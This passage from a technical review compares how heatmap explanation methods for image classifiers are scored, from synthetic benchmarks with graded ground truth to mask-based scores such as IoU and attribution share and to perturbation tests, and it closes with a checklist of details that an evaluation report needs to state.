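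This bias matters when some of the methods being compared produce more graded maps than others. Stalder and colleagues describe the Explainer's masks as effectively binary, partly because its training rewards sharp transitions. Such masks have an advantage on soft IoU over Grad-CAM's soft blobs, regardless of which method better reflects the classifier.

### What graded ground truth would take

A graded ground truth would give each pixel a number for how much the model relies on it. Even perfect knowledge of the model doesn't settle these numbers, because "how much" is ambiguous when pixels interact. Suppose two pixels are both bright. If the model outputs 1 only when both are bright, removing either one lowers the output by 1, so each seems responsible for all of it. If the model outputs 1 when at least one is bright, removing either one changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. Whoever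 builds the ground truth has to choose a rule for sharing the credit, and a heatmap method that follows a different rule will look wrong.

FunnyBirds comes close to supplying graded values, though for parts instead of pixels. Its rendered birds belong to 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To measure the importance of a part, Hesse and colleagues render the bird again without it and record how far the network's score for the species falls. This is an improvement over blacking out pixels, because the network's training images include birds with missing parts and so resemble the new renderings. However, the measurement assumes that each part acts separately, which Hesse and colleagues say need not be true of the real network.

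But the benchmark then adds up the heatmap's attribution within each part and uses rank correlation to compare the five totals with the measured importances, which discards the magnitudes. Suppose removing the parts lowers the network's score by 5.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. A heatmap with totals of 0.210, 0.205, 0.200, 0.195 and 0.190 gives the parts almost equal attribution, yet it has a perfect rank correlation. The cosine similarity between the two lists is only 0.52, so a stricter test could use the same data.

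Across 24 combinations of explanation method and network, Hesse and colleagues found that heatmaps were fairly good at locating the important parts but poor at ranking them by importance. They suggest that either the methods are flawed or a heatmap is too simple a summary of what a network does. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) applies the same kind of intervention to silhouettes of the birds, again part by part.

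*AttributionLab* instead makes the flat mask correct. Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a network by hand so that it counts the pixels of several colours and reports the most common one. Each pixel of a colour adds the same amount to that colour's total, so a heatmap should be flat across those pixels, and soft F1 is a fair score. This is less exact between colours, because the network converts its totals to probabilities, and a pixel of the strongest rival colour then lowers the target's probability more than a pixel of a weak one. *XAI-Units* (2025) also argues for handcrafted models, because a trained network may have found its own solution to a synthetic task.

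The hand-set network does provide signs, because pixels of rival colours count against the target. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Passing the test required a soft F1 of at least 0.5. Integrated Gradients failed when its reference image was black and passed when the reference had the true background colour, a very dark grey. The network can't test whether a heatmap gets unequal strengths right, because all pixels of the same colour have equal strength.

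Graded values for every pixel do exist in climate science. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 cells, and calculated an output for each map as a sum:

F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each cell i has its own curve Cᵢ, made of straight segments, which is zero when the temperature is average. The cells don't interact, so cell i contributes exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ) relative to an average ocean. These contributions can be negative, so they can be scored with cosine similarity but not with soft IoU.

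These values describe the formula, which the network behind the heatmaps was only trained to imitate. Mamalakis and colleagues used so many examples to make the imitation nearly perfect, but they accept that some difference always remains. Neighbouring cells also have similar temperatures, so a network could rely more on one cell and less on the next with little loss of accuracy. The larger limitation is that the formula adds up separate cells, which is very different from recognising a horse. A follow-up, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), makes each contribution depend on neighbouring pixels, to suit convolutional networks.

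Another option is to take graded values from a second model. Amorim, Abreu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability*, used ProtoPNet, a network that classifies an image by its resemblance to stored examples and maps that resemblance in the process. On microscope images of lymph nodes, they compared these maps with heatmaps from ordinary networks, using ten scores that included SIM. SmoothGrad and an occlusion method came closest overall. However, a ProtoPNet map explains only how ProtoPNet classified the image. The two kinds of network agreed on at least 95% of the images, but they may have used different pixels. Amorim and colleagues also point out that the ProtoPNet maps are smooth, which may have favoured methods with smooth heatmaps.

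None of these benchmarks gives a graded value for every pixel of an ordinary photograph. Magnitude Aligned Scoring, which *FRInGe* (2026) uses, tests attribution magnitudes without ground truth. It starts from a blurred image, restores the pixels in order of attribution, and checks whether the model's confidence recovers in proportion to the attribution restored. If the first few pixels hold half the attribution, restoring them should recover about half the confidence.

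Partly restored images are unfamiliar to a network, though, and *AttributionLab* shows that this can distort test results. Zhang and colleagues ranked explanation methods by an insertion test, which also restores pixels in order, and compared the ranking with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.42 when their network ignored unfamiliar colours, but only 0.02 when they made it respond erratically to them, as a trained network might.

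## Choosing scores and reporting them

Applying several scores to the same heatmaps shows what each one leaves out. Suppose an image has 4,096 pixels, with a target object A of 247 pixels, which is the mask, and an irrelevant object B (the distractor) of 100 pixels. Here are four possible heatmaps:

- Strong distractor: A has the value 1, B has 0.8 and the background has 0.001.
- Weak distractor: the same, but B has 0.1.
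- Single pixel: one pixel of A has the value 1 and everything else is 0.
- Two levels: 123 pixels of A have the value 1, the other 124 have 0.4, and everything else is 0.

| Heatmap | Top-247 IoU | IoU at 0.5 | Attribution share | Soft IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong distractor | 1 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Weak distractor | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Single pixel | undefined | 0.004 | 1 | 0.004 |
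| Two levels | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Control: 1 at every pixel | undefined | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The single-pixel map has no defined top-247 IoU because its zeros tie. Random tie-breaking gives about 0.03, the same as for the control.

As in the letters-and-boxes example, top-247 IoU is the same for both distractor maps. IoU at 0.5 separates them, but only because B's value in the strong distractor map, 0.8, is above the threshold. If B's value were 0.49, B would hold 16% of the attribution and the IoU would still be 1. The two-level map has all its attribution on A, but its IoU at this threshold is only 0.50, lower than the strong distractor's 0.71.

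The attribution share is 1 for both the single-pixel and the two-level map, so it doesn't show how much of A they cover. Soft IoU is different for all four maps, but it gives similar scores, 0.75 and 0.70, to the strong-distractor map, which has attribution on the wrong object, and the two-level map, which has uneven attribution on the right one. That unevenness may not be a fault.

For general use, the attribution share and the top-K IoU make the best pair. The share falls when attribution lands outside the object, and the top-K IoU falls when the strongest pixels don't cover the object.

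*A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the same pair to score explanations of electrical signals and calls the two scores complementary for this reason. Pairing the share with soft IoU is less useful, because the two are equal whenever the whole object has the value 1, as in both distractor maps.

Even together, the two scores can fail to reflect large differences in value within A. If one pixel of A has the value 1, the rest of A has 0.001 and every pixel outside A has 0, both scores are 1, while soft IoU is 0.005. Whether that heatmap is wrong depends on how much the model relied on each pixel.

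### Choosing by purpose

Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, list what each of several scores measures. For example, the pointing game checks whether the most important point is inside the mask, and the attribution share measures how much attribution is inside it. They also advise matching the score to the heatmap's shape, with overlap scores for compact heatmaps and peak or share scores for diffuse ones. This is risky when comparing methods, because each method would be scored with the test that suits it best. It is safer to choose the score based on what the comparison is meant to measure, before looking at the heatmaps.

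If the aim is to find the extent of an object, the user needs only the binary map, so thresholding discards nothing useful. The right score is then IoU at the threshold the user will apply. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) chooses this threshold on held-out images. A low IoU may only mean that the threshold is wrong. For example, lowering the threshold to 0.4 raises the two-level map's IoU from 0.50 to 1. Pixel average precision helps to distinguish a bad threshold from a bad heatmap.

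Users who care about outlines could add the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point in one region to the nearest point in the other. But a single stray pixel can determine its value, and Karagoz and colleagues found that it was more sensitive to the threshold than any other score they tested.

To detect reliance on a distractor, the evaluator needs a mask of the distractor as well as the target. B's share is 0.24 in the strong-distractor map and 0.04 in the weak one. Since B covers only 2.4% of the image, its lifts are 9.9 and 1.6, so even the weak distractor gets more than its proportional share. The evaluator should then remove the distractor and see whether the prediction changes, because the heatmap may be wrong.

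Comparisons between explanation methods should start with a score that uses only the order of pixels within each image, such as top-K IoU, because attribution values mean different things in different methods. The share of attribution inside the mask is still worth reporting. A method with a high top-K IoU and a low share ranks the right pixels highest but puts much of its attribution outside the mask.

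When the same model is scored at different points in training, the images and the explanation method stay the same, which removes many sources of error. The main danger is that the share can rise just because the heatmaps become sharper, as it did after squaring the values in the sixteen-pixel grid. Squaring did not change top-K IoU, so a rise in both scores is better evidence that attribution has moved onto the object than a rise in the share alone.

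Some training methods directly reward attribution inside the mask. A high share of attribution there then shows that the training achieved its target, but the model may still depend on the background. Testing for that dependence requires a measure that wasn't part of the training, such as accuracy when the background changes.

### Agreement among mask-based scores

Some scores agree because of their formulas, as IoU, Dice and relevance rank accuracy do on top-K maps, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

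Scores that use graded values can disagree with thresholded ones about which method is best. Karagoz and colleagues tested four explanation methods on four datasets, using IoU, the pointing game, the attribution share and the Hausdorff distance. They computed one version of each score from the graded values and another after keeping the top 10% of pixels, then standardised the results and averaged them. With masks that cover the whole object, the averages give these rankings:

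| Dataset | Ranking from graded values | Ranking from the top 10% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 2D shapes | Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, plain gradients | The same |
| 3D shapes | Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, plain gradients | Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients |
| Brain MRI | Guided Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients |
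| Chest CT | Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, Guided Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM | Plain gradients, Guided Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients |

The winner changes on two of the four datasets. Thresholding may not be the only cause, because the graded version of the distance also uses a different formula. As printed, it multiplies attribution by distance without dividing by the total attribution, so a nearly blank map gets a good score unless the evaluator rescales the maps first.

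The paper also reports rank correlations between graded and thresholded scores, from 0.67 on the 2D shapes down to −0.17 on chest CT. These correlations are based on how well each method's heatmaps match four kinds of mask (whole object, outline, box and point), not on how the explanation methods rank against one another.

### Agreement with perturbation tests

*AttributionLab*, the benchmark with hand-set weights, gives the clearest comparison with perturbation tests. Besides insertion, Zhang and colleagues tried deletion and Sensitivity-N, which removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the change in output correlates with the total attribution of those pixels. The table adds their results to the insertion results given earlier. Each figure is the rank correlation between a test's ranking of explanation methods and the soft F1 ranking.

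| Test | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network responds erratically to them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Because the mask is correct here, the disagreement counts against the perturbation tests.

With ordinary photographs, it is harder to tell which score is wrong. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, tested eight methods on ImageNet and correlated each method's scores across images. On a ResNet-50, whether the peak fell inside the object's box correlated only weakly with insertion and deletion scores (between −0.22 and 0.09). They advise against using the pointing game or other localisation tasks to evaluate explanations.

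The low correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The peak hit the box in 80 to 93% of images, and having so few misses limits how strongly a hit-or-miss score can correlate with a continuous one. At a 90% hit rate, the maximum correlation with a normally distributed score is about 0.6.

Insertion and deletion scores were negatively correlated (−0.64 to −0.72), which Vandersmissen and Oramas interpret as a sign that the two tests reflect opposite notions of a good explanation. But an image that the network recognises easily tends to keep a high class score throughout both tests, which improves its insertion score and worsens its deletion score. That alone could produce a negative correlation across images. Ranking the eight methods by their average scores avoids this problem and gives a correlation of −0.62, but with only eight methods this could be chance.

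Their blurring experiment is more convincing. Blurring the SmoothGrad heatmaps raised the insertion score from 0.387 to 0.565, while the pointing game score barely changed, from 89.5% to 89.0%. The insertion score therefore depends partly on how smooth a heatmap is.

Changes in training can also affect localization and perturbation scores differently. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify brain tumours, with and without a reward for Grad-CAM heatmaps that stay consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The reward raised the share of attribution inside the tumour from 11.2% to 18.0% and pointing-game hits from 27.2% to 36.0%. Insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third perturbation test stayed at 0.57.

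The changes in the insertion and deletion scores are smaller than the standard deviations across the five groups of patients, about 0.06 to 0.07, so the perturbation tests may show no real change. The mask is also doubtful as ground truth, because earlier work cited by Akter and colleagues shows that information outside the tumour can predict its type in this dataset.

Perturbation tests often disagree among themselves too, which makes them a poor final authority:

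- Klein, Lüth and colleagues, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, compared the rankings that different faithfulness tests gave to 17 explanation methods. On images, the tests agreed significantly better than random rankings in only 44% of cases on average, ranging from none for occlusion to all for Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients.
- Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, included random maps, edge maps and a centred blob as controls. No faithfulness test consistently ranked all three badly, and changing the colour that replaced removed pixels could change the rankings.
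- *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) scored explanations that were known to be perfect. Two tests that should have given 1 averaged 0.79 and 0.78, with standard deviations of about 0.3.
- *DocXEval* (2026) found strong correlations among five faithfulness tests on document tasks, but two others correlated with none of the rest.

### What disagreement proves

When a mask-based score and a perturbation test disagree, neither can replace the other, and a claim that one method is best applies only to the score used to support it. The heatmap may still be faithful, because the mask may mark pixels the model didn't use, or the model's outputs on the altered images may be unreliable. Both scores may also be correct but measure different properties, as the share and soft IoU do. The share ranks the single-pixel map above the strong-distractor map, and soft IoU reverses that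 order, because the share measures concentration and soft IoU also measures coverage.

Finding the cause requires information that doesn't come from either score, such as the hand-set weights in *AttributionLab*. Without that information, it makes sense to report both results and say which property matters for the intended use.

Agreement between tests can also mislead. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* reports that faithfulness tests with similar mechanisms tend to rank methods alike. Two tests that both remove pixels in steps may therefore agree because they share the same error.

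### What a report must state

*From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) argues that mask-based scores are harder to manipulate than faithfulness tests, because they usually have at most one setting, and faithfulness tests have at least three. That is true of the formulas, but preparing the heatmap adds settings. Ten pooling rules, two normalisations and six threshold rules alone allow up to 120 versions of IoU. A reader needs the following details to know which version a paper used.

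| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Pooling | How the colour channels became one number per pixel |
| Sign | Whether negative values became zero, became positive or stayed negative |
| Normalisation | The formula, and whether it came before or after any smoothing or resizing |
| Threshold rule | The rule, its value, how it handles ties, and which images the authors used to choose it |
| Mask source | Who or what made the mask, and any evidence that the model uses those pixels |
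| Mask size | The average fraction of the image covered, and the range |
| Trivial baselines | Scores for uniform, random, centred and edge-detector maps under the same procedure |
| Spread over images | The number of images, the variation between them, and any exclusions |

*Playing the network backward* (2026) sets a good example on some of these points. It specifies absolute values and no normalisation for its pointing game, and gives the replacement colour and patch size for its perturbation tests. Relying on software defaults is risky because they can differ between scores. Hedström (2024), in a tutorial on the evaluation library Quantus, prints the default settings of two scores, only one of which takes absolute values. The library also supplies constant, random and edge-detector maps, so trivial baselines are easy to add.

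Mask size matters most when targets are large. In satellite images, a class can fill the whole picture, so every top-ranked pixel is inside the mask whatever the heatmap looks like (*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, 2025). *xaitimesynth* (2026) offers versions of ranking scores that correct for mask size.

When methods are scored on the same images, the reported spread should include the spread of their per-image differences. Suppose two methods differ by 0.02 in mean IoU over 100 images, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the two sets of scores are treated as independent samples, the gap has a standard error of 0.028 and could easily be chance. But if the per-image differences have a standard deviation of only 0.05, the standard error is 0.005 and the gap is probably real.

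*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes that anyone introducing a score should also say how a method could get a high result without a better explanation. Simple changes to the heatmaps can raise the scores here without adding any information about the model. Taking square roots of the two-level map turns 0.4 into 0.63 and raises its IoU at a threshold of 0.5 from 0.50 to 1. Squaring the strong-distractor map raises its share from 0.75 to 0.79.

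Several signs suggest that an evaluation is faulty:

- A map made without the model, such as a centred blob, scores as well as the real methods.
- A blank map gets a good score, or an attribution share is negative or above 1.
- One method's IoU stays the same at every threshold while the others fall, which suggests that its maps were already binary.
- The authors tuned the settings on the test masks, or tuned them for their own method only.
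- IoU at a fixed threshold improves a lot, but top-K IoU and average precision don't.
- The headline result is a large percentage gain over a score close to zero.
- The authors left out images on which a method produced a blank heatmap, without saying how many.

An evaluator can also repeat the comparison with another reasonable normalisation or threshold. If the winner changes, the evaluation hasn't shown that either method is better.
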